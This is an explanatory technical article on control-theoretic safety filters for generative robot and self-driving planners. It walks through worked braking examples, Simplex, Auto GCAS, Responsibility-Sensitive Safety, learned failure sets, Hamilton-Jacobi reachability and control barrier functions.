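# Safety filters from control theory for generative planners in robots and self-driving vehicles

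## What a safety filter does and what a generative planner is

A safety filter checks each action that the main control software proposes while a robot, car or aircraft is operating, and changes the action if it could lead to a failure that no later action could prevent. Control engineers built such filters for controllers whose correctness they could not prove. Developers now also use them with generative planners, which produce actions by sampling from a learned model, much as an image generator produces pictures. "Planner" here means whatever component proposes actions to get the task done, which control papers call the nominal controller, the primary controller or the task policy.

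A car approaching a stopped lorry illustrates the basic terms. The state is a set of numbers that is enough to predict what happens next, here the gap to the lorry, d, and the car's speed, v. The action is what the planner can adjust at each control cycle, here the car's acceleration. The failure set contains the states the car must never enter, here those where d is below zero because the car has hit the lorry.

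Suppose the car's brakes can slow it by at most 8 m/s², so that it needs v²/16 metres to stop from speed v. The car is 40 metres from the lorry, travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the planner proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for the next half second. The filter's monitor, which checks whether a proposed action keeps the system recoverable, calculates that the car would then be 29.75 metres from the lorry at 21 m/s, with a stopping distance of about 27.6 metres. The car could still stop in time, so the filter passes the action unchanged. Half a second later the planner proposes the same acceleration again. This time the car would end up 19 metres from the lorry at 22 m/s and need about 30 metres to stop, so the filter hands control to its fallback, a safety-oriented control kept in reserve. Here the fallback is full braking, which stops the car about two metres from the lorry.

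A switching filter either passes the planner's action or replaces it with the fallback. An optimising filter looks for the action closest to the planner's among those that satisfy a safety condition. This condition is often built from a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the system may approach the boundary of the safe region. With the numbers above, the optimising filter would brake at about 6.2 m/s² instead of 8. This is gentler, but it leaves the car at the limit where full braking can only just keep it safe, so a real design would add a margin.

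### Not having crashed is not the same as being safe

When the filter stepped in, the car had hit nothing and was almost 30 metres from the lorry. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example, in which a car is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. No control input can prevent the crash, but a check that looked only for collisions would report no problem until impact.

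The definition of safety therefore has to include the future. A safe set is a set of states outside the failure set, chosen so that some available control can keep the system in the set forever. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines this using a model f that gives the next state from the present state x and an action. Leaving disturbances aside, a set Ω is safe if it contains no failure state and there is a control rule π such that f(x, π(x)) lies in Ω for every x in Ω. For the car, the states with v² ≤ 16d form such a set, with full braking as π. It is the largest safe set, because from any state outside it the car cannot stop in time even with full braking.

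Smaller safe sets are easy to find but mostly useless. For example, the set of all parked positions is safe because a parked car can stay parked, but a car confined to that set could never drive anywhere. Much of the engineering effort goes into finding a safe set large enough for the robot or car to do its job.

A safe set lets the filter check only the state each action leads to, instead of an infinite future. Every action it approves leaves the car in a state from which braking still works, so the fallback is available at the next cycle and every cycle after that, whatever the planner proposes. This holds only if the filter's model accurately describes how the car and its surroundings move. On a road wet enough to halve the car's deceleration under braking, a car at 21 m/s needs about 55 metres to stop, but the filter in the example would have approved a gap of 29.75 metres.

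### From factory software to fighter jets

The best-known early design addressed the fear of updating working control software in industry. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant whose line manager refused a proven process improvement because the technician who had written the control programs was gone and the last attempt to modify them had brought the whole process down. In their Simplex architecture, new and possibly faulty software runs the plant, while a trusted safety controller stands by and takes over when the new software violates limits on the plant's behaviour. In their demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum, and audience members could rewrite the control software as it ran and add any bugs they liked. Their changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

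Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program may rearrange the list but not alter its items. A single pass then checks that the result is in order, and the slow program runs if the check fails or time runs out. The output is always correct, however bad the fast program is. Sha's aviation example is the Boeing 777, which has its own elaborate control program and a second controller based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747. The elaborate program should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

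A safety filter on a vehicle is less reliable than a check that a list is sorted, because the sorting check can examine the whole list, while the filter has to rely on sensors and a model of motion.

Aerospace engineers use the broader term runtime assurance for systems that monitor an unverified controller while it runs and override it when necessary. A leading example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014. It continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. When the predicted path would only just clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level and then pulls up at 5g.

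In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn of nearly 9g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an account by one of the system's developers, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 F-16s. Such counts differ partly because people disagree about what qualifies as a save. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the Air Force Safety Center credits the software with the recoveries in three F-22 incidents, while Lockheed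 Martin is certain of only one. The exact total matters little, because the system has clearly saved pilots' lives. Before it entered service, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command.

Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering, because pilots might switch off a system that interfered. One pilot indicated that a single false pull-up would probably be enough. An intervention against an action that would have been safe is a false refusal. To define one for this system, the developers used a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they decided that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late.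 The system also stays inactive during landing, during aerial refuelling and after the failure of a subsystem it depends on. Such restrictions are part of its operating domain, the conditions under which the system is designed to work and its guarantee is meant to hold.

It is less clear how much of this success carries over to a robot with a learned planner. The ground does not move, and the aircraft carries a map of it. The aircraft's planner is a trained pilot who almost never flies at a hillside on purpose, so the filter rarely intervenes, whereas a learned planner may trigger its filter many times an hour.

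### How generative planners produce actions

Auto GCAS works without a model of how the pilot behaves. It treats the pilot's commands as being of unknown quality, and a safety filter can treat a generative planner's commands the same way.

A diffusion planner for a car might produce a trajectory, a list of positions the car should pass through over the next few seconds. To train it, developers add varying amounts of random noise to trajectories recorded from competent driving, then train a neural network to estimate the added noise from the noisy trajectory and a description of the scene. In use, the planner starts with a list of random numbers. The network estimates the noise in the list, the planner removes a little of it, and they repeat this until the list resembles a real trajectory.

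Flow matching also turns noise into a trajectory, but more directly. During training, developers blend a list of random numbers with a recorded trajectory, weighting the noise by 1 − s and the trajectory by s, where s is between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict the direction from noise to trajectory, which is the recorded list minus the random one. To generate an action, the planner starts from noise at s = 0 and follows the predicted direction in small steps to s = 1.

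Both methods start from random numbers, so they can produce different trajectories for the same scene, which is much of their appeal. If half the recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a model trained to output the average of what they did would steer into the obstacle, while a sampling model can pick a side. However, nothing in the procedure prevents a sampling model from occasionally producing a trajectory that goes down the middle and hits the obstacle.

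A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start from a model already trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Some of these models output movements the way a chatbot outputs text, one token (a unit of text) at a time. Their developers divide the range of each joint into, say, 256 steps and give each step its own token. Others have a diffusion or flow-matching component that generates a short burst of continuous movement.

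Language models can also serve as planners. Given a description of the situation, the model writes the next step, such as "overtake" or "pick up the knife", and conventional control software turns it into motion. Because the proposed action is a phrase, a safety filter has to predict the physical result of carrying it out.

A world model is a learned model that predicts future observations from actions. For example, it might take the current camera view and a proposed turn of the steering wheel, and predict the view a second later. Predicting every pixel takes a lot of computation, so many world models work on a latent, which is a compressed representation of an image or text produced by a learned encoder. An image with several hundred thousand pixel values might become a few hundred numbers. Together, these numbers may contain the distance to a lorry ahead, even if no single number represents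 it. A planner can use a world model to compare possible actions, and a safety filter can use one when the equations of motion aren't available.

### Why engineers put the check outside the planner

A student can write the proof for the braking rule v² ≤ 16d. For a network with billions of learned parameters that takes camera images as input, there is no agreed statement of what to prove, because nobody can specify mathematically every image that shows a lorry. Researchers have verified some neural network controllers, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that the complexity of these systems often rules out a rigorous guarantee. Fixing the random numbers makes a diffusion planner repeatable, which helps with debugging, but it doesn't protect against images that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the network's training data.

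Testing alone is not a practical way to show that a planner is safe enough. Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a planner fails that rarely would take about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one vehicle running continuously. The test would have to start again each time the planner was retrained.

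With a separate filter, the engineers' safety proof has to cover only the monitor, the fallback and the model of motion, not the task or the planner's internals. The proof therefore gets no harder when the planner gets bigger, and it remains valid when the planner is updated. Developers can also test new planner software on real hardware without relying on it to protect the hardware.

A filter adds cost and more components that can fail. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simple controller would do the job or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. They also warn that a filter does not remove the need for some confidence in the planner. Generative planners in cars and around people are about the clearest case for a filter, because the stakes are high and no proof that the planner itself is safe is available.

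### Neighbouring safeguards

The word "filter" also describes software that blocks objectionable text or images from a chatbot. Such a content filter can block an output without replacing it, because an empty reply injures nobody. A car travelling at 20 m/s, however, keeps moving if it receives no command. A control engineer's safety filter must therefore always have an action to replace the one it rejects, and most of the difficulty of building the filter is ensuring that such an action exists.

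Safety training changes the planner itself. Developers penalise collisions during training or show the network examples of careful driving, so the planner proposes fewer dangerous actions and a filter has to intervene less often. But training only makes dangerous actions less likely. If the planner still proposes a fatal acceleration, the training can't stop that command from reaching the wheels.

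An emergency stop acts on the machine when a person presses a button or a sensor reading crosses a fixed threshold, without checking whether stopping will still help. Stopping is also not always safe. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard, and an aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so designers of filters for fixed-wing aircraft have used a circling path in clear air as the fallback.

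## Deciding what the filter must prevent

Before engineers can build a safety filter, somebody has to turn a requirement such as "do not hit anyone" into a failure set, which is the set of states the filter must prevent. The state must contain every quantity the requirement depends on. To keep a car away from pedestrians, the filter needs their positions and a minimum distance. If the designer chooses half a metre, the failure set contains every state in which a pedestrian is less than half a metre from the car. The failure set can't include a requirement about something missing from the state, such as whether a pedestrian is frightened.

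Engineers usually write the failure set as a margin, a function of the state that is negative inside the set and positive outside it. The standard choice is the signed distance, which is the distance to the edge of the failure set, with a minus sign for states inside. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a test case in which a car must avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.5 metres, with x² + y² − 0.25 as the margin. This isn't a true distance, since a car one metre from the centre gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, but the sign is right, and only the sign determines what counts as a failure. The size still helps the algorithms that search for safe actions, because a steadily shrinking margin shows that the state is approaching failure, unlike one that jumps from 1 to −1. Designers combine several requirements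 by taking the smallest margin, so a car three metres from a lorry and 0.4 metres from a wall has a margin of 0.4.

### Worst-case and probabilistic promises

A safety guarantee means that a particular class of failure will not happen under stated conditions. The designer states these conditions in the operating domain: the roads, the weather, the time of day, how hard the vehicle can brake and what other people may do. People sometimes object that guarantees promise absolute safety, which nobody can deliver, but Hsu and colleagues call this a misinterpretation.

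Whatever the filter's model can't predict, such as a gust of wind, a worn brake pad or another driver's foot, enters the mathematics as a disturbance d. A worst-case requirement sets bounds on the disturbance and demands that the state stay outside the failure set F at every future step, for every sequence of disturbances within the bounds. A probabilistic requirement assumes a distribution of disturbances instead and demands that

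P(the state is outside F at every step) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the probability of failure that the designer will accept.

δ can cover either the whole journey or a single step. Both versions are in use, and the difference matters a great deal. Suppose a filter runs ten times a second and has a one in ten thousand chance of failing at each step. An hour contains 36,000 steps, so if the failures are independent, the filter has about a 3 per cent chance of getting through the hour without failing.

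Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner, which may bump into things occasionally, but not for driving. They worry that a car could fail every time in some rare situation and still meet its target, because the situation is rare. A worst-case requirement covers every situation within its bounds, however rare, but none outside them. The designer therefore has to choose bounds wide enough to include what really happens and narrow enough to let the car move.

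### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt to do this for road traffic is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They acknowledge that a car surrounded by vehicles on a busy motorway cannot stop one of them from hitting it, and that it can avoid ever being in that position only by staying parked. RSS therefore requires that the car never cause a collision and that it compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. It is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm someone.

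The model formalises five rules:

1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something other drivers give you, not something you take.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. Imagine that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a response time ρ to react, and in the worst case it is accelerating throughout that time. Then it brakes until it stops. Let v be the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. Let a be the most the car behind will accelerate, b the least it will brake, and B the most the car in front will brake. The car behind needs a gap of at least

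d_min = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance it covers before reacting, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

As an example, two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, one behind the other. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the rear car travels 10.4 metres before it responds and 57.8 metres while braking, and the front car travels 25 metres, so the gap must be about 43 metres, or just over two seconds of driving. If the engineers can assume that their own car, the rear one, will brake at 6 m/s² or more, that change alone reduces the required gap to about 24 metres, or just over one second.

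Under RSS, a gap below d_min is dangerous and requires a "proper response". The car may keep accelerating at up to a during its response time, then must brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. In a safety filter, the distance check would be the monitor and the proper response the fallback. The proof that the car never hits the one in front uses induction over time. Each time the gap becomes too small, the response restores a safe gap or stops the car before contact, and the argument repeats from there. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises this rule in KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of moving systems, and proves that no collision can occur. This confirms the rule's logic but does not show that the values of a, b and B are true of real cars.

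The second rule needs a sideways version of the same calculation. It assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other for the response time, then brake sideways, and it requires them to end up a small distance apart. A situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthways and sideways, and the response depends on which gap became too small last. If a car in the next lane drifts over, the proper response is to stop moving sideways towards it. If the cars were already in line, the one behind brakes.

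Each pair of vehicles gets its own check, and the car obeys the strictest of the resulting limits. This takes little computation, but it works only because the required responses can never contradict one another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a rule that tells drivers to speed up when another car approaches fast from behind. If the car ahead were braking, the driver would have to speed up and slow down at the same time.

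At junctions, RSS gives one route priority over another. A green light gives a driver priority, but the driver must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop. RSS applies the same rules to pedestrians with different parameters. If someone standing in a residential street is assumed to have a half-second response time and to accelerate and brake at 2 m/s², a car must be able to stop outside a circle of radius 50 centimetres around them. A pedestrian waiting on the pavement at a red light does not have priority, so the car may pass at normal speed.

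The fourth rule is the hardest to make precise. If drivers had to assume the worst about what a building hides, they would have to expect a car approaching at enormous speed and could never pull out of a side road. RSS therefore lets a driver assume that hidden vehicles keep below some reasonable speed and that other drivers also follow the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions happen if everyone follows the rules, even with hidden vehicles. If someone doesn't, RSS may not clearly assign responsibility for a collision. Suppose a car follows another at a proper distance, and the leader swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The follower may be unable to stop or swerve, but it made a permitted assumption, and the leader hit nobody.

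### Who chooses the numbers

A driver cannot know how hard the car in front can brake. Setting its assumed braking limit, B, very high covers nearly every car on the road, but with no limit the formula gives the gap needed behind a stationary car, and 43 metres becomes 68. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters matter and argue that regulators should set reasonable values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. The choice is partly social because, as *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out, RSS draws a line between assertive and aggressive driving, and where that line lies depends on what a particular society accepts.

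The engineering body IEEE (2022) published a standard, IEEE 2846, that lists the minimum assumptions a safety model must make about other road users in a set of driving scenarios. These assumptions are limits on quantities such as speed, braking and change of heading. For a car following another, the relevant limit is how hard the leader may brake. According to *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), IEEE chose an Intel engineer, Jack Weast, to lead the working group, and Intel contributed RSS as a starting point. A 2025 amendment adds lane changes and more types of road user, and a companion document gives guidance on choosing values for the limits.

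The standard covers less than its name suggests. According to the working group's description on IEEE's *WG* page, it excludes errors of perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves open how the operating domain should affect the assumptions. According to *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026), the standard also has no procedure for checking conformity and does not guarantee that two conforming vehicles are safe around each other.

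The assumptions are supposed to cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate. Researchers can find the limits by measuring real traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) takes the highest value observed in each scenario from almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen. In 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the leader's hardest braking was about 2 m/s².

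That value is far too low for B. In the example above, with the car's own braking at 4 m/s², it gives a required gap of zero, because the leader would take 99 metres to stop and the follower only 68. The three hours of calm traffic didn't include an emergency stop. Measured limits need far more data than this, and the data are least likely to contain the events that matter most.

The zero also reveals a flaw that Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) described in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a paper that Intel funded. The formula compares only where the two cars stop. If the car behind has better brakes, it can hit the leader while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is further back. With the campus figure, the follower gains about 2.2 metres on the leader before their speeds match, so they crash if the initial gap is smaller. The original proof ruled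 this case out by assuming that the leader could brake harder than the follower's minimum. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover it.

Their more serious criticism is about friction. Brakes fade when hot or wet, owners fit better tyres, and two cars on a snowy road can have very different grip if one is on a cleared track and the other is slightly to the side. They calculated distances for two cars at 25 m/s with a range of assumed braking abilities and got results from 1.4 to 727 metres. Always keeping the largest distance would be safe, but nobody would buy a car that did so.

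They suggest dividing the operating domain into many small ones, such as dry flat motorway or icy hill, and proving safety separately in each with its own bounds. Only the judgment of which small domain the car is in is then probabilistic. They acknowledge that this doesn't remove the uncertainty. A car that mistakes black ice for wet tarmac will keep too short a distance, because the proof it relies on doesn't cover ice. But the choice of domain is easier to test than a vague claim about all roads, and the car can switch to the bounds for ice early, for example before a bridge in near-freezing weather.

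### The freezing robot

Worst-case assumptions about people can leave a robot with no permitted motion, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. For example, suppose a robot is in a station hall where people stand four metres apart in a grid. If each person may walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction, the areas they could reach within two seconds cover the whole floor. A filter that requires a path clear of all those areas would reject every path. It would also reject standing still, because somebody could walk into the robot.

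Hsu and colleagues mention the equivalent on the road, where early self-driving prototypes took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe gap on a moderately busy motorway. In another example, from Koopman and colleagues, a child could be hiding behind any parked car, but a vehicle that assumed there was a child behind every one would cause permanent gridlock.

One option is to change the failure set so that contact counts as a failure only while the robot is moving. The filter then needs to look ahead only until the robot could stop. A robot moving at 1 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² stops in 0.5 seconds, over 0.25 metres. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 0.75 metres in that time, so one metre of clear space is enough, plus an allowance for reaction time. However, this specification permits collisions in which a person walks into a stationary robot. RSS involves a similar trade-off because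 it considers who is responsible for a collision.

The other option is to narrow the assumptions according to context. Koopman and colleagues would have a car drive normally past parked cars at night, more slowly when children are nearby, and very slowly after a ball rolls into the road. Careful people drive this way, but the safety guarantee then depends on judging what is likely, which worst-case reasoning was meant to avoid.

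### Requirements that distances don't capture

The failures so far have all been defined by positions and speeds, but many of the things people want a robot not to do are hard to define that way. Nakamura and colleagues worked with a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. A spill is easy to see in a photograph, but there is no obvious signed distance to "spilled", and a state that tracked every sweet would be unmanageable. They therefore trained a classifier to recognise spills from camera images.

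The failure set depends on what the objects are and what could happen to them. A robot holding a full cup above a laptop would pass a collision check because the cup touches nothing, but the cup could spill. Holding a dry sponge in the same position is harmless.

Exceptions in traffic law make failure sets harder to write. A ban on crossing a solid line is easy to write as a failure set, but the law allows drivers to cross the line to get round a broken-down van blocking the lane. To apply that exception, the filter needs input that distinguishes a broken-down van from one waiting at a light. A police officer can also temporarily reverse the usual rule by waving cars through a red light. RSS could accommodate this, because it takes priorities as an input and an officer could change them just as a traffic light does. But its proofs don't cover how the car interprets the gesture, so if the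 car mistakes "stop" for "go", the filter will correctly enforce the wrong failure set.

### Getting the failure set from a language model

Researchers have tried using language models to identify common-sense hazards, such as water damaging a laptop. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first build a labelled three-dimensional map of the scene from 50 to 200 camera images with depth. For each object in the map, they then ask GPT-4o whether it is unsafe to move what the robot is holding above, under or around that object, whether the robot should be more cautious near it, and whether the gripper may rotate. They ask about twelve spatial relationships in all, repeat each of those questions several times and take the majority answer.

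The answers become constraints in an optimising filter. For "not above the laptop", the software extends the laptop's measured shape upwards beyond the robot's reach and fits smooth, rounded boxes around it. A function g equals 1 on the surface of each box and is larger outside, so g − 1 can serve as the control barrier function h. Near objects that call for caution, the filter lowers the limit on how fast the arm may approach the boundary. In one demonstration, h could normally shrink at a rate of up to h², but near such an object the limit was a quarter of that. For the rule against tilting a cup, the filter penalises rotation but does not forbid it. Brunke and colleagues used a penalty to reduce the risk that no action satisfies all the constraints.

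On a test set of more than 50 constraints, asking the model for every constraint in one prompt gave 29 per cent precision and 78 per cent recall. Asking separate questions raised precision to 60 per cent and recall to 99 per cent. The model then missed almost none of the real constraints, but four in ten of those it produced were unnecessary, and each unnecessary constraint can make the filter refuse safe actions. For a safety filter, this is still better than missing real constraints. The recall figure is probably too high, though, because the researchers adjusted the prompt until it performed well enough on their validation data.

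In the robot experiments, people steered the arm by remote control through 40 trajectories for each method. With a cup of water in a scene containing a laptop and books, the arm violated a constraint 59 per cent of the time without a filter, 42 per cent with a filter that knew only about collisions, and never with the semantic filter. The semantic filter also prevented all violations in the other scenes. This is good evidence that the filter enforces the constraints it receives, but much weaker evidence that they are the right constraints, because the experiment counted violations of constraints that the language model had generated.

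The filter also worked with diffusion policies, a type of generative planner. As they carried out five transport tasks in a real kitchen, the filter stopped them from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove. Nothing in the scenes moved unless the robot moved it, so the experiments did not test what happens when, for example, someone slides the laptop under the cup.

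### Getting the failure set from a picture

Some failures are easier to show than to describe. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user specify a failure with a single image while the robot is in use. An encoder turns that image and the current camera view into latents, and a small network trained for this step maps both to a space where similar failures lie close together. If their similarity exceeds a threshold, the current state counts as a failure. The researchers trained the filter by treating random images from its training data as possible failures, so it needs no retraining when the user supplies a new image.

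Agrawal and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method. They take image pairs that people have labelled as showing the same failure, compute a similarity score for each pair, and choose the threshold so that all but a fraction α of the pairs pass. A new pair showing the same failure will then pass with probability at least 1 − α, provided it comes from the same kind of data. This guarantee covers recognising the failure but not predicting whether an action will lead to it. They assume that the prediction errors are small.

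In a simulated driving task, the filter's fallback kept the car out of the failure set from 92.4 per cent of 250 starting states that were truly safe. The rate was 90.8 per cent for a filter trained for one fixed failure, so the added flexibility did not measurably reduce safety. Both figures fall far short of a worst-case guarantee. Without the extra network, the rate fell to 83.6 per cent and the filter misclassified almost half of the unsafe states as safe.

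The researchers had a real robot arm replay 30 recorded motions that swept chocolates across a table and close to a forbidden region. With the filter on, fewer than 2 per cent of the measured distances were below the allowed minimum. They set α to 0.1, which permits the system to miss one matching failure in ten. A smaller α made the filter activate earlier and keep the chocolates further from the region.

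A picture also doesn't specify which feature of the scene is forbidden. A photograph of chocolates in a corner might mean that the corner is off limits, or that the chocolates must not end up in a pile. In this experiment, the relevant feature was the chocolates' position, because the researchers had trained the similarity measure on labels computed from it. A user who meant something else would need a measure trained on different labels. The method also assumes that the forbidden image resembles what the robot saw in training.

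## Building the filter when the system's motion is known

Once engineers have defined the failure set, they need to construct a safe set, a monitor and a fallback. The three main methods are Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, control barrier functions and predictive filters. In their basic form, all three assume that the filter's model is correct and that the filter receives the exact state.

A car that has to stop before an obstacle shows how they differ. The car is d = 30 metres from the obstacle, travelling at v = 15 m/s, and can brake at up to b = 6 m/s². If it braked fully from now on, it would stop in v²/(2b) = 18.75 metres, which is h = d − v²/(2b) = 11.25 metres short of the obstacle. The planner proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s².

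### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assigns every state a safety value V. This is the smallest margin the system will have from that state onwards if the filter always picks the best action and the disturbance is always as harmful as its bounds allow. If V is negative, the filter cannot rule out a failure. The states where V is zero or more form the largest safe set.

To find V, a computer starts from the margin itself and looks one step further into the future on each pass. Hsu and colleagues give the rule as

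V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_w V_{k+1}(f(x, u, w)) },

where g(x) is the margin in state x, u is the action, w is the disturbance and f gives the next state. At the end of the time horizon V equals g, and the computer works backwards from there until the values stop changing.

Suppose a car is 10 metres from the obstacle and moving at 15 m/s, with time steps of half a second and no disturbance. Before the first pass, its value is the gap, 10 metres. Its best option is to brake fully, which brings it to 3.25 metres at 12 m/s after half a second, so the first pass lowers its value to 3.25. The second pass lowers it to −2, which shows that the car will crash whatever it does. After five passes, which cover the 2.5 seconds the car needs to stop, the value settles at −8.75, which is 10 minus the stopping distance of 18.75. The computer does this for all states at once, and each pass needs only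 the values from the pass before. For a car moving towards the obstacle, the final value equals h, so the car at 30 metres has a value of 11.25.

The term g(x) in the formula makes the computation count failures that happen before the end of the horizon. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes states from which the system can be in the failure set exactly at the end of the horizon from states from which it can enter the failure set at any time before then. Safety requires avoiding both. Without g(x), a simulated car that drove through the obstacle and out the other side would count as safe.

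The max and min make the calculation a game between the filter and the disturbance. Bansal and colleagues use the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The filter steers one, and the calculation treats the other as a disturbance that moves to bring them too close. The calculation also picks the disturbance after the filter's move, so it can be the worst response to that move. This is unrealistic for wind or another pilot, but a guarantee that holds in this case holds for every other disturbance within the bounds. For the car, suppose that slopes can add or remove up to 1 m/s² of acceleration. In the worst case the car then brakes at only 5 m/s², and the value falls from 11.25 to 7.5 metres.

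Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician who worked on pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, showed how to measure how close a pursuer gets to its target instead of asking only whether it catches it. The margin g similarly measures how close the system comes to a collision. In continuous time, the rule for V becomes a partial differential equation called the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation.

Given V, the filter passes the planner's action u if V is at least zero in the next state for every allowed disturbance. Otherwise, it applies the action that makes the worst-case next value of V as large as possible. This is the least restrictive safety filter possible, because it rejects an action only if taking it could make failure unavoidable. The planner can therefore do its task as well as the safety requirement allows.

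Computing V can take too much memory and time. The computer usually stores V on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 values. Six variables need a trillion values, or four terabytes at four bytes each, and the twelve variables of a basic drone model need a trillion times more. Hsu and colleagues put the limit at six continuous variables, and *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts it slightly lower. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) adds that even small problems take seconds to minutes, and that each solution applies to only one arrangement of obstacles. The robot therefore needs a new value function if someone moves a chair.

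Engineers can sometimes split a system into smaller parts and solve each separately. They can also train a neural network to approximate V without a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, 2026) does this for test problems with up to 80 dimensions. Earlier networks often became inaccurate over long horizons, so Feng trains the network backwards through short windows of time, using the result for each window as the starting point for the next. Approximating V with a network loses the grid method's safety guarantee, because the network may give a positive value to a state from which a crash is unavoidable. Hsu and colleagues suggest using the learned control rule only as a fallback and checking it by simulation before each use.

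### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function can be built without computing the largest safe set. The engineer proposes a function h that is non-negative on some safe set, possibly a smaller one, and proves that the available actions can keep h non-negative.

The idea goes back to the 1940s, when the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that a system stays in a set if h is not decreasing anywhere on the set's boundary. This leaves open what to do inside the set. Some later methods required h never to decrease at all, which is far too strict. The car's h changes at a rate of

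ḣ = −v(1 + a/b),

where a is the acceleration. For a moving car, this is negative unless the car brakes fully, so a rule that h must never decrease would make the car brake fully with the obstacle still a kilometre away.

The modern condition lets h decrease, but more slowly as it approaches zero:

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with a constant decay rate γ. Under this condition h can shrink towards zero but never cross it, just as a bank account never becomes overdrawn if the owner spends at most a tenth of the balance each day. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, show that the condition is not needlessly strict. If any control rule can keep the system inside a bounded set described by a suitably smooth h, then some α exists for which h meets the condition.

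For the car, the condition becomes a limit on acceleration:

a ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

With γ = 1 per second, the limit is 6 × (11.25/15 − 1) = −1.5 m/s². The planner proposed +1 m/s², so the filter brakes the car gently at 1.5 m/s² instead. When h reaches zero, the limit is −6 m/s², and the filter applies full braking.

The decay rate γ determines how early the filter intervenes. With γ = 2, the limit in the same state would be +3 m/s² and the planner's action would pass. With γ = 0.5, the car would have to brake at 3.75 m/s². Inside the safe set, then, a smaller rate makes the filter more cautious. *A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) associates small rates with weaker enforcement of safety, but this is true only outside the safe set, where h is negative and a larger rate requires a faster return. If a computer updates the action at intervals, γ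 must also be smaller than one divided by the length of the interval, which means below 10 for a filter running ten times a second. Otherwise, h could fall below zero between updates.

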